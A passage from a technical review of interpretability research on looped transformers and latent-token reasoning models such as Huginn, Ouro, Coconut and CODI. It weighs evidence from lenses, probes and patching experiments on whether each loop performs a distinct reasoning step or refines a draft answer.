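Huginn's loop clearly can't replace writing out the steps, but this is weaker evidence on whether the loop calculates in steps. Writing also adds a full run of the loop for every token and lets later tokens attend to results already written. A model might complete two steps in its loop and still fail most problems that need five. The flat curve is also not typical of all looped models. Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on direct answers rose from 6.5 percent after one loop to 23 percent after four.

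### Answers that change from wrong to right

Von Busch (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about Huginn in a 30-hour research sprint organised by BlueDot Impact, which supports newcomers to AI safety research. Von Busch first repeated earlier work on CODI, which reasons with latent tokens, and then studied Huginn, arriving at the coda lens independently of Lu and colleagues.

The main example in BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* is 732 + 359. Huginn ran 32 iterations for each token and correctly wrote 1091. For the third digit, the top-ranked token changed from 0 at iteration 22 to 9 at iteration 23, and the probability of 9 kept growing. With only 16 iterations, Huginn would have written the wrong digit. In a true-or-false puzzle, the probabilities likewise settled on the correct answer over 16 iterations. In a question about cakes sold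 by a bakery, the decoded tokens included "adding". The write-up gives individual examples and doesn't report how often such changes happen.

The 0 in the addition example is a wrong answer rather than an intermediate value. The tens column gives 3 + 5 = 8, and the 1 carried from 2 + 9 makes it 9. A model that added the digits first and then the carry might show an 8 before the 9.

Gradual refinement and step-by-step calculation explain equally well why decoded answers go from wrong to right. In gradual refinement, each iteration improves an estimate of the whole answer. For example, when the rule 0.5s + 1 is applied repeatedly, each value is a better estimate of 2, but none is a step in a calculation.

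The coda lens also has a built-in bias toward showing refinement. After the fourth layer, it shows what the model would output if the loop stopped there. Training rewarded the correct next token whatever the number of iterations, so for 2 × 3 + 1 it favoured an output of 7, never the intermediate result 6. The coda lens might therefore never show a 6, even if the model had calculated it and stored it in some other form.

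A better test would use questions in which the intermediate value is a poor estimate of the answer. When the answer is 7, a model might well rank 6 highly because it is refining a rough estimate. In (9 − 1) − 6, the intermediate value is 8 and the answer is 2, and neither digit appears in the question. If 8 rose in the model's ranking and 2 then overtook it, that would be much harder to explain as refinement.

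Wang and Reid concluded that both Huginn and Ouro refine their answers iteratively. When they gave Ouro 47 + 38, the state at the end of the second loop decoded to "eighty", but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth loop. They describe "eighty" as a partial answer. It could be a rough estimate of 85, or the tens part of a calculation that handles tens and ones separately, so this example is also consistent with both accounts.

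### Correct answers without the expected steps

Searching for an intermediate value assumes that the model has to compute it. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that a transformer can answer many multi-step problems correctly without computing the intermediate values. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2, which has no loop, on chains such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The model had to give the last value without writing the others.

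When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work step by step. It solved all test problems with up to five steps, the most it had seen in training, and 99 percent of those with six. Activation patching located the intermediate results at the end of each equation, and the model failed completely when the researchers stopped it from attending to the previous equation.

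When the equations were shuffled during training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to around 40 percent. The model seemed to have learned the shortcut of stringing the numbers together with their signs. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9, without calculating b. The shortcut fails if b = 3 − a, because the signs of the 6 and the 2 then have to flip.

The errors matched this explanation. For five-step problems with the equations in order, the shuffled-data model got 92 percent right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20 percent when one did, and 4 percent when two did. Large models from 2024 had the same weakness when they answered directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two.

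Huginn could use a similar shortcut on some of the questions that Lu and colleagues gave it. The four examples in the prompt for their 67-question test contain only addition and subtraction, as in (2 + 5) − 1. A model can combine those three numbers at once, without ever representing the intermediate result, 7. Lin and colleagues did not study a looped model, so this is only a possibility for Huginn. If Huginn does work this way, no lens will find ordered steps on such questions.

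Some calculations allow a model to discard information about its intermediate values. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models, using only final answers, to multiply a running value by the next number and add 1, modulo a fixed number. For example, if the running value is 2 and the next number is 3, the new value is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. With modulus 50, one design solved problems longer than any in its training, but the logit lens barely showed the early running values, and the values became clear only near the end.

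Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that the answer doesn't always depend on the exact running value. If the next multiplier is 10, running values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, because 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which is 31 modulo 50. The model can therefore get the right answer without distinguishing 3 from 8. With a prime modulus such as 11, multiplying two different values by the same nonzero number always gives different results. The same design also solved long problems with modulus 11, and the lens showed much more of the expected sequence.

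### Looped models whose steps are readable

The modulus-11 model is evidence that a looped model can learn readable steps from final answers alone. Liang and colleagues trained the same design on a related task, following chains of links between entities. At the marker where the model reads out its answer, the logit lens recovered each intermediate entity in turn. When they replaced the state there with one from another problem, the model usually applied the next link from the original problem to the substituted entity, so it was using the value the lens showed.

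*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found two ordered steps in a model with two loops. The task was to combine facts the model had learned separately. For example, after training on the facts that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol, the model had to name the wife of Alice's son. After the first loop, the output layer assigned a probability of 1.000 to the intermediate person, who is Bob in this example. On questions from its training, the model gave the correct final answer 8.8 percent of the time if it stopped after one loop and 100 percent of the time after both.

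Even a perfectly readable step did not guarantee a correct answer. For entities the model had seen only in single facts, it still decoded "Bob" with a probability of 1.000, but only 8.3 percent of its final answers were correct. The hidden state pointed in a rather different direction from the vector that normally represents Bob at the model's input. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two in roughly equal parts before the second loop, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

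The "Bob" reading came from the token for the first relation, "son", not from the last token of the question. Lin and colleagues also found intermediate results at earlier tokens, at the end of each equation. Lu and colleagues decoded only the last token, so their lenses could not have shown results at earlier ones. For example, in (2 + 5) − 1, Huginn could calculate the 7 at the closing bracket, before it reaches the subtraction.

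### What a lens can miss

Checking every token would still miss intermediate values stored in a form that the output layer cannot decode. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a 30-million-parameter looped model that follows chains of up to ten links between invented entities. The correct answer reached first place in 334 of 340 test questions, typically at the first iteration for one link and at the fourth for ten. The intermediate entities did not meet the study's criterion for detection through the output layer at any iteration, and the answer reached first place in a single large jump.

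Chains with more links took more iterations, as expected if the model works step by step, but decoding with a lens did not reveal the steps. The model may store the intermediate entities in another form, or it may combine several links at once, since it covers ten links in about four iterations. Lam-Muir notes that the result agrees with Lu and colleagues' findings in Huginn, and that the readable steps in *DiscoLoop* suggest that training determines whether intermediate values can be decoded.

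Wang and Reid tried to improve on the logit lens by correcting for the layers that a state has yet to pass through. They used the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had developed for standard transformers. It multiplies a state by a matrix of the average effects that small changes in that state have on a later state, then applies the output layer. In Huginn, each lens worked only for states in the one or two iterations before the later state for which it was fitted, so Wang and Reid fitted a series of lenses. For questions such as the capital of the country famous for sushi, the series showed the right answer, "Tokyo", from the second or third iteration through to the last.

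When Wang and Reid fitted lenses to only some of the iterations, concepts seemed to build up over the loop. With one lens for every iteration, most of that trend disappeared, and the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through most of the loop. An apparent sequence of steps in a calculation could also be an artefact of how the lenses are spaced.

The Jacobian lens also misses almost all information that the model is holding for later, because it measures a state's influence on the next token. It could therefore miss an intermediate value that the model doesn't need until a few tokens later. Other lenses normalise the hidden state first, which discards its length, but *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) points out that some looped models carry that length from one iteration to the next. In any case, failing to read a value is weak evidence that it is absent,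 since Merin found that even a digit copied from the question is hard to read at the last token.

### Probing for an answer before the model can give it

A trained probe can detect information that doesn't appear in a ranking of the vocabulary. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used probes to test whether, at a given point in training, a looped model's state contains information about an answer that the model can't yet produce. The task was again to follow links between entities and involved no arithmetic.

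Lam-Muir trained one model on questions written in symbols and another on the same kind of question in English-like sentences. Each started with short chains and moved to longer ones after getting more than 95 percent of new questions right. The English-like model took 13,055 epochs to master three-link questions, compared with 70 for the symbolic one. In that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-link questions right, but it then mastered them in 8 epochs. Nobody could have told from its answers alone whether anything useful was developing inside it during the three-link training.

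Lam-Muir then trained linear probes on hidden states from just before the answer, using only questions that the model could not yet answer correctly. There were 40 possible answers.

| | English-like sentences | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseline from answer frequencies | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Uniform chance | 2.5% | 2.5% |
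| Answers the probe ever got right | 16 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Both probes scored significantly better than probes tested on shuffled labels (p ≈ 0.013 for the English-like model and 0.001 for the symbolic one). But the probe for the English-like model beat the answer-frequency baseline by less than one percentage point. The symbolic result is more convincing because its score was more than twice that of either control.

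Lam-Muir describes this as weak information about the future answer and says it does not show that the model has already worked the answer out. Partial information would be enough to produce this result. For example, ruling out half of the 40 answers would raise the accuracy of a random guess from 2.5 to 5 percent. A probe can also combine pieces of information that the model never uses.

Lam-Muir could not establish whether this information grows during training. Questions were removed from the test once the model answered them correctly, so the test set changed along with the model. Either change could have raised or lowered the probe's accuracy, so Lam-Muir decided not to plot a curve.

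These probes also don't show the order of events inside the loop, because they tested for the final answer and not for the intermediate entities. Lam-Muir argues that the next step is to transplant an intermediate entity from one problem into another and check whether the model applies the remaining links to it. Liang and colleagues did this with their small models, but Lu and colleagues left activation patching in Huginn to future work.

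## Does each pass through the loop add a step of reasoning?

The states decoded from Huginn are consistent with two accounts. Each iteration might perform the next step of the calculation (the step-by-step account) or repeat the same processing on a better draft of the whole answer (the refinement account). Further evidence comes from training experiments, accuracy after each iteration, and tests of how information passes between iterations.

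### What a loop can do in principle

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can simulate T written steps of reasoning in T loops. Written reasoning is already a kind of loop, since the model runs through its layers once for each token. A looped model with spare positions for storing results can keep each result there instead of writing it. It can also work at many positions at once, so one loop may produce several results.

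The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the model computes them, and a shortcut or a guess that improves with each pass may be easier to learn. The scratchpad matters too, because a model that answers directly after the question has no spare positions and would have to store its intermediate results at the question's tokens.

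In the team's experiments, looped models learned tasks that need a lot of depth without doing just one step per loop. A single layer that ran 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6 percent accuracy, while a one-layer model without looping got none right. Adding one number per pass would take 31 passes, so the looped model must combine several numbers at a time.

In another task, the model must start from the last letter of a sequence, find that letter's previous occurrence, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times. A single layer run six times was right 99.5 percent of the time, although one jump per pass would complete only six of the 32 jumps. Six passes could be enough if each doubled the length of the jumps (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), but accuracy alone cannot show whether the trained model does this.

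### Looking up one fact after another

The best evidence that passes add steps of reasoning comes from tasks that combine stored facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". An ordinary transformer identifies John Lennon in its early layers and must then look up his spouse in its later ones. If training stored that fact only in the early layers, the later layers cannot use it. A looped model can still use the fact because it runs through the same layers again.

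One experiment tested whether a loop helps a model combine facts, using 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts. During training, the models saw every fact on its own, but 5 percent of the facts never appeared in questions that combined two facts. The test questions combined pairs of these held-out facts. A four-layer model without a loop failed completely. Running the same four layers twice let the model learn to answer these questions in about 7,000 passes through the training data, and running them four times reduced that to about 2,000.

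An ordinary model with eight separate layers also failed, although it has the same depth as four layers run twice. The logit lens detected the intermediate entity (Lennon, in the example) only around layer 7, too late for the model to look up the second fact. In the looped model, the entity was available during the first iteration. Kohli and colleagues corrupted the start of the question, then restored the original hidden state at the first relation's token. Restoring it at any layer of the first iteration helped to recover the final answer, so the model was using the information stored there. In this task, the looped model looks up one fact in the first iteration and the next fact in the second.

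Looping does not guarantee this result. The *DiscoLoop* model, for example, found the intermediate person but usually could not use this information with held-out facts. Chance also plays a part. Kohli and colleagues trained one looped design on longer chains from five random starting points, using standard initial weights. Although all five models had the same capacity to represent a solution, one gained nothing from extra iterations, one used them to solve longer chains, and the other three gained to varying degrees but got worse when the loop ran too long.

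### How many steps fit into one pass

For the longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added longer questions only once the model had mastered shorter ones. The model learned chains of up to 13 facts when it ran its four layers six times, and up to 16 when it ran them eight times. In both cases, that is about two facts per iteration.

Running more iterations after training let these models handle longer chains, of up to 17 and 24 facts. This fits the step-by-step account, in which each extra pass should allow extra steps. But only models trained with more than four iterations benefited, and the extra passes eventually did harm. The correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew, peaked and then shrank, even on chains the model had already solved. If the model had simply finished its steps, it should have kept the answer. Supplying the input again on every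 pass did not solve the problem.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models could do well on long chains without reasoning through every step. Models trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well even on chains of 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states in a 60-fact example with states from a different example, only changes near the end of the chain had much effect. Several entities in that dataset could lead to the same next entity, so the starting point mattered less as the chain grew longer, and the last few relations nearly determined the answer. The team removed this shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, so that different starting points always lead to different ends.

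One design does force a single step per pass. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trains a one-layer block to detect whether a path connects two points in a network. The block's attention can reach only neighbouring points, so information travels one link per pass. Trained on paths of up to five links, the model solved paths of up to eight, but only if it ran at least as many passes as there were links. With one pass fewer, it did no better than guessing. This sharp threshold shows how step-by-step work can appear in a model's accuracy, but it results from the restriction on attention, so it is not evidence that an unrestricted model would learn the same method.

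Without the restriction, the threshold disappeared. Chen also trained a model to judge statements about family relations from shuffled sentences. On chains of five relations, accuracy was already 69.8 percent after one pass, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and rose gradually to 81.7 percent after 12 passes. Refinement would produce gradual improvement, but a model that sometimes takes a wrong step could produce the same curve.

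The results also depend on how developers score the early passes during training. When Chen trained the network model to give the final answer after every pass, it answered about 65 percent of the 12-link questions correctly after one pass. No information can have crossed 12 links by then, so the model must have been using clues such as how densely connected the network was. A wider version of the model solved 84 percent of 10-link questions when training scored only the last pass, but 51 percent, close to chance, when training scored every pass.

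Ouro is also trained to produce the final output after every loop, which could encourage similar shortcuts. But intermediate supervision doesn't always encourage shortcuts. Altabaa and colleagues' modulo-23 model learned to work in steps when each iteration had to produce only the values computable by then.

Steps can also occupy different token positions instead of different passes. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduces LOTUS, a method that places blocks of latent tokens between a question and its answer and updates all the blocks together on each pass. LOTUS trains the model so that, after the last pass, the first block decodes to the first written step, the second block to the second, and so on.

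With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and completed the reasoning phase 2.5 times faster. Decoding the blocks recovered most of the expected steps. A variant used a separate decoder to train block 1 at iteration 1, block 2 at iteration 2, and so on. It was about as accurate at this model size. So a looped model can represent the steps of a solution without assigning one step to each iteration.

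### The same stages in every loop

Researchers have also compared what layers do in different loops. In ordinary transformers, early layers tend to gather information from many tokens, middle layers to form a representation useful for many tasks, and late layers to turn it into a prediction. Blayney and colleagues call these stages mixing, embedding and refinement, and measured each of them after every layer of every loop.

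For mixing, they used the entropy of attention, which is high when a token attends evenly to many others. They divided it by its largest possible value at that position, then averaged over tokens:

mixing score = average over positions i of H(i) / log i,

where H(i) is the entropy of the attention from the token at position i. If the fourth token attends equally to itself and the three tokens before it, its score is log 4 / log 4 = 1. If it attends equally to only two of them, its score is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and if it attends to only one, its score is 0.

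For embedding, they averaged the hidden states over a science question and a candidate answer, then trained a linear probe on these averages to pick out the correct answer. For refinement, they used the logit lens to see which answer the model would rank highest if it stopped at a given layer.

In most of the models studied, each loop went through all the stages of an ordinary transformer. Ouro's mixing scores rose and fell within each loop much as Llama's do over its full depth, although Ouro had looped from the start of its training. Parcae matched a non-looped version of itself. In the converted Llama, however, the loop repeated only the middle stages, and the layers before and after it handled the first and last.

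In Ouro, the refinement measure also fell and rose again within the later loops. The early layers moved the state away from a form that the output layer can decode, and the late layers brought it back. Each of these loops thus starts from a state close to a prediction and ends with a new prediction.

Huginn was the exception for mixing, and its pattern was unlike that of any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalisation, which prevents the few extremely large hidden-state values that help to produce the stages in other models. When they disabled the feed-forward network that creates these values, the stages departed from the usual pattern, which supports their explanation. The probe for correct answers improved over Huginn's first ten or so iterations and then levelled off, which is consistent with the loop refining a draft.

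The repeated stages show that loops do similar kinds of work, but each loop may still work on different content. The mixing score measures how widely attention spreads, not what it retrieves. Someone adding a column of numbers repeats one routine for every number and still makes progress. The fact-finding model of Kohli and colleagues performs a similar lookup in each pass, so it might well show repeated stages too.

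### Does each loop start again?

Wang and Reid gave the larger Ouro model, which runs its 48 layers four times, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of loop 1, their lens showed only words like "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in loop 2 and remained in loops 3 and 4. For a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of loop 1.

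In the boot riddle, the order from shape to country looks like a step of reasoning. However, the later loops do not seem to continue from a stored "Italy". Wang and Reid used their lens to carry the state from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. "Italy" was readable at both points but did not survive the transfer, although much of the rest of the state did. The same method did carry "Italy" within a single loop.

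They conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop rebuilds its internal representation from that form. Interventions support this. To change a concept in Ouro, they had to maintain the change through every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original.

"Re-derived" could mean either that the next loop works out Italy again from the boot, or that it translates an "Italy" that the previous loop passed on in another form. The lens uses an average linear approximation, so it would miss a nonlinear translation. Since Ouro does not receive the input again, anything that loop 3 uses must come through states from the end of loop 2, at that token or earlier ones. Its loops could therefore pass on the result of a step even if its form changes.

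Huginn's state does not store content for long, even though the content stays readable across iterations. Wang and Reid replaced the input that Huginn receives on every pass with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at iteration 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. Weakening the input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four iterations ruined the output on all eight prompts.

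Huginn therefore seems to continually recompute its answer from the input, which fits refinement much better than a long chain of stored steps. But the prompts were short and may need only one or two steps, which four iterations might be enough to complete from scratch. A problem that normally takes Huginn ten iterations would be a stricter test.

In a looped model, a new token at iteration 3 normally attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens had at iteration 3. To save memory, a model can instead keep only the earlier tokens' final keys and values and use them on every pass. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which this hardly changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse. Later tokens in Huginn therefore do not need results that earlier tokens held only partway through the loop, though each token could still use its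 own intermediate results.

Ouro needs keys and values from the matching loop. This could mean that its loops hold different steps of reasoning, or only that they encode the same content differently.

The difference may come from training rather than from looping itself. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of iterations and found that the memory-saving change lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 percent. Models trained with a varying number of iterations tolerated the change much better. They also trained a smaller network to predict the final state of the prompt's tokens directly, then ran only one normal iteration. This lowered average benchmark accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points, so most of the loop's effect on a prompt in these models does not require every iteration.

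### Ouro's accuracy after each loop

If each loop added a step of reasoning, later loops should help most on problems with many steps. Merin had Ouro-1.4B answer the first 200 GSM8K test problems directly, stopping after each loop in turn. The table compares the results with Zhu and colleagues' figures for two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, most of which test knowledge.

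| Benchmark | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Share of the total gain made at loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 23.0% | 82% |
| HellaSwag | 55.2% | 71.2% | – | 74.3% | 84% |
| MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | – | 67.5% | 73% |

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, yet nearly all of the accuracy gain comes at loop 2. The gain from loop 2 to loop 4 is 3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 7.5, so it could be zero. HellaSwag involves no arithmetic, but accuracy on it rises in much the same way. The gain at loop 2 is therefore poor evidence that the second loop performs a second step of arithmetic.

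A simpler explanation is that Ouro's output after one loop is weak at everything. When Ouro writes out its reasoning, its GSM8K accuracy is about 43 percent with one loop and 75 to 77 percent with two to four, according to another team's figures, which Merin cites. Written steps leave much less to compute before each token, so if the second loop mainly supplied a missing step, it should matter less here, but it remains just as necessary. In Wang and Reid's results for ordinary text, the top-ranked next token is the same after loop 3 as after loop 4 for 92 percent of tokens, which also suggests that little changes late in the loop.

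These averages could hide a minority of problems that need a third or fourth step. Sorting the problems by number of steps would help, although problems with more steps are also longer and harder in other ways.

### Looped and ordinary models of equal depth

A looped model that runs four layers six times can perform as many successive operations as an ordinary model with 24 layers. Comparing the two shows what a model gains or loses by repeating the same operations. Saunshi and colleagues compared such models at sizes of up to a billion parameters, training each on 250 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also tested the models on closed-book questions, which require memorised facts, and on reasoning primitives, which are simple artificial tasks that need little knowledge.

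| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The model that repeats four layers had much less factual knowledge than the 24-layer model, which has six times as many layers to store it in, but did better on the reasoning primitives. Saunshi and colleagues take this as a sign that looping favours reasoning over memorisation. Looping could help because these tasks need the same operation several times, but it could also help by letting the model refine its answers.

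*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) did not find the same advantage. The researchers trained 116 models with a depth of 20 layers, using one, two, four or eight loops, and fitted a formula in which running a block r times is worth r^φ separate blocks. A φ of 0 would mean that repeating a block adds nothing, and a φ of 1 that it is as good as adding new blocks. They measured 0.46, so for predicting text, running a block four times is worth about 4^0.46 = 1.9 separate blocks. Looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference on maths problems and reasoning primitives.

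Schwethelm and colleagues trained on at most 47 billion tokens, far less text than Saunshi and colleagues used, and describe the link with reasoning as unresolved. Their exponent suggests that an ordinary model's layers do different jobs and that one repeated block cannot fully replace them, but it is little evidence about whether each pass performs a step of reasoning.

Schwethelm and colleagues also found that φ depends on training. When they sent the learning signal back through only the last half of the iterations, a shortcut similar to the one in Huginn's training, φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. They suspect that the early passes no longer learn properly. Huang and colleagues found that the same kind of shortcut helps a model settle. When they ran models for 64 iterations, perplexity rose by more than 25 percent in one trained through all five of its iterations, but by at most 2 percent in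 one trained through only the last two. Neither team tested it directly, but these results suggest that the shortcut favours interchangeable passes, as in refinement, over passes that each do something new.

### Where both accounts hold, and how to separate them

A model can use both methods by taking a few steps and then refining or holding the result in its remaining iterations, as the modulo-23 model does once it has solved an equation. Ouro fits this pattern on the boot riddle, where a new concept appears in loop 2 and little changes afterwards. A single pass through Ouro's 24 or 48 layers also has room for several steps, since Lin and colleagues' 12-layer model solved five-step problems without any loop. So even if Ouro does calculate in steps, it is unlikely to take exactly one per loop.

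Both accounts predict that harder questions take more iterations, so observing this can't distinguish between them. A better test would change an intermediate value at different iterations. In ((9 − 1) − 6) × 3, the intermediate values are 8 and then 2. Researchers could replace the 8 in the hidden state with a 7, which should change the answer from 6 to 3. If the model works in steps, the replacement should have an effect only until the model has computed the 2, because after that it no longer uses the 8. If every pass recomputes the whole answer, a later replacement should still change it, provided that enough iterations remain.

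The researchers would have to repeat the replacement on each later pass, since both Huginn and Ouro tend to restore the original content. They would also need to find where the model stores the 8, if it computes an 8 at all. Wang and Reid's input swap is a rough version of this test, and its result favours recomputation in Huginn on simple questions. Nobody appears to have replaced a single intermediate value at different passes in Huginn or Ouro during a multi-step calculation.

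## What is found in models that feed hidden states back in place of words?

In one small CODI model, which reasons with latent tokens, researchers found the intermediate results of simple word problems and replaced one of them. The model then gave the answer that matched the replacement much more often than it did after a random change, though still not very often. Both CODI and Coconut learn from solutions written out in full, which is probably one reason their steps are easier to find.

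### From written steps to latent tokens

Coconut's training removes the written steps in stages. For GSM8K, Hao and colleagues replaced each of the first three steps with two latent tokens and then deleted any remaining steps, leaving six latent tokens and the answer. GPT-2 solved 34.1 percent of the test problems when trained this way, compared with 16.5 percent when trained only on questions and answers and 42.9 percent when trained to write its steps. Training with all six latent tokens from the start gave 14.4 percent, so feeding hidden states back did not help without written steps to guide the training.

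Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single set of weights on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the steps and then the answer. As the student, it produces six latent tokens and then the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum:

α × teacher's prediction error + β × student's prediction error + γ × distance between their hidden states.

Training measures the distance at every layer, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". It never compares a latent token with a written step, so the model can use the six latent tokens in any way that produces the right state at the colon.

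The developers also leave the last step out of the teacher's text. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its state at the colon would contain little about the reasoning. Including the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7 to 31.7 percent, and removing the distance term lowered it to 24.5 percent.

Neither method assigns specific results to specific latent tokens, but both make it more likely that solution steps can be read from those tokens. These models also learn to write solution steps from the same kind of final-layer state that serves as a latent token. In the middle stages of Coconut's training, the remaining written steps often depend on the result of a deleted one, so a latent token that carries this result helps the model predict them. By contrast, Huginn needs no specialised training data, as Geiping and colleagues point out, and its training never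 replaced written steps with passes through the loop.

### One word problem, decoded

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all with six latent tokens. They applied the logit lens to the states these models feed back.

In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly. Its states decoded as follows, where states 0 to 5 are the six latent tokens and state 6 is the model's output after it processes the last of them.

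| State | Top-ranked token | Others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| 1 | 30 | −20, 20, 300 |
| 2 | end-of-text marker | whereas, plus |
| 3 | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 7.0, 44, 4 |
| 5 | answer marker | 30, 332 |
| 6 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The crossword numbers appear in state 0 and their product in state 1. The sudoku numbers appear in state 3 and their product in state 4. State 5 contains the 30 again, and state 6 gives the total. This order closely matches the written solution, but the lists also include numbers that belong to no step, such as 44 and 300. With ten candidates per state, a reader could piece together other calculations, so a single example is weak evidence.

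### How often the expected steps appear

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search program and ran it on 1,194 test problems. The program works backward from the correct answer, checking whether the numbers each step uses appear among the top ten tokens of earlier states. It counts a solution as found only if it finds every step.

In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the program found the dataset's own solution for 54 percent of the problems the model answered correctly. This rose to 65 percent when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93 percent when a step could also take its numbers directly from the question. The other three models mostly held results without the numbers that produced them. For those models, the program found a solution in 65 to 71 percent of correctly answered problems if it could use numbers from the question, and in only 8 to 17 percent otherwise.

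Across the four models, the rate for wrong answers was 24 to 36 percent, even with numbers from the question. As a control, the program also looked for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

The method itself causes part of the gap between right and wrong answers. The search first looks for the correct answer among the top ten tokens at the answer position. That answer is always there when the model is right, but only about half the time when it is wrong, so the search fails in the remaining wrong cases before it examines any latent token. Solutions from other problems usually end in a different number and would tend to fail at the same point. Incorrect calculations that happen to reach the right answer would have been a stricter control.

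A second method does not require a known solution. It takes the top-ranked integer in each state as the result of a step and searches for numbers and an operation that could have produced it. It then changes one of those numbers in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. For example, if Carmen had solved 6 crosswords, the state that decoded to 30 should decode to 60. The researchers made three such changes for each step in 460 problems with suitable numbers.

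For the Coconut version of GPT-2, this method found a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67 percent when each step had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, which may make miscalculation more likely. In the Coconut version of Llama, the rates were up to 49 percentage points lower than in the GPT-2 version, so the training method alone does not determine how readable the steps are.

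These checks are better evidence than a matching list of numbers because they test a prediction about how a decoded value will change. But they change the question rather than the latent tokens themselves, so they cannot show that the answer depends on those tokens, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim this.

### Does the model need its latent tokens?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stopped the latent reasoning early and made the models answer immediately. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no latent tokens. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 percent of those steps before their answers settled. If a model can give the same answer without latent tokens, it does not need them to explore several paths in parallel, which is how Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut solves ProsQA, one of the two sets.

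On GSM8K, the latent models did need some of their tokens. But they had always trained with a fixed number, so some of the change in their answers when they had fewer could come from the mismatch with training.

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues designed a fairer comparison in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (2025). They trained one CODI model to answer directly, write its steps or use latent tokens, depending on a marker after the question. All three modes share the same weights and benefit from the same written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models the same way. The table shows how much better the latent mode did than the direct mode on GSM8K.

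| Model | Study | Gain from latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama | Cywinski and colleagues | +4.9 points |
| CODI, Llama | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | −2.4 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | +5.9 points |
| Coconut, Llama | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | +0.9 points |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | −0.3 points |

Shen and colleagues reported a gain of 24.7 points for CODI on Llama, but they compared CODI with a separate model trained without written steps. Most of the gain seems to come from training on those steps, which also improves direct answers.

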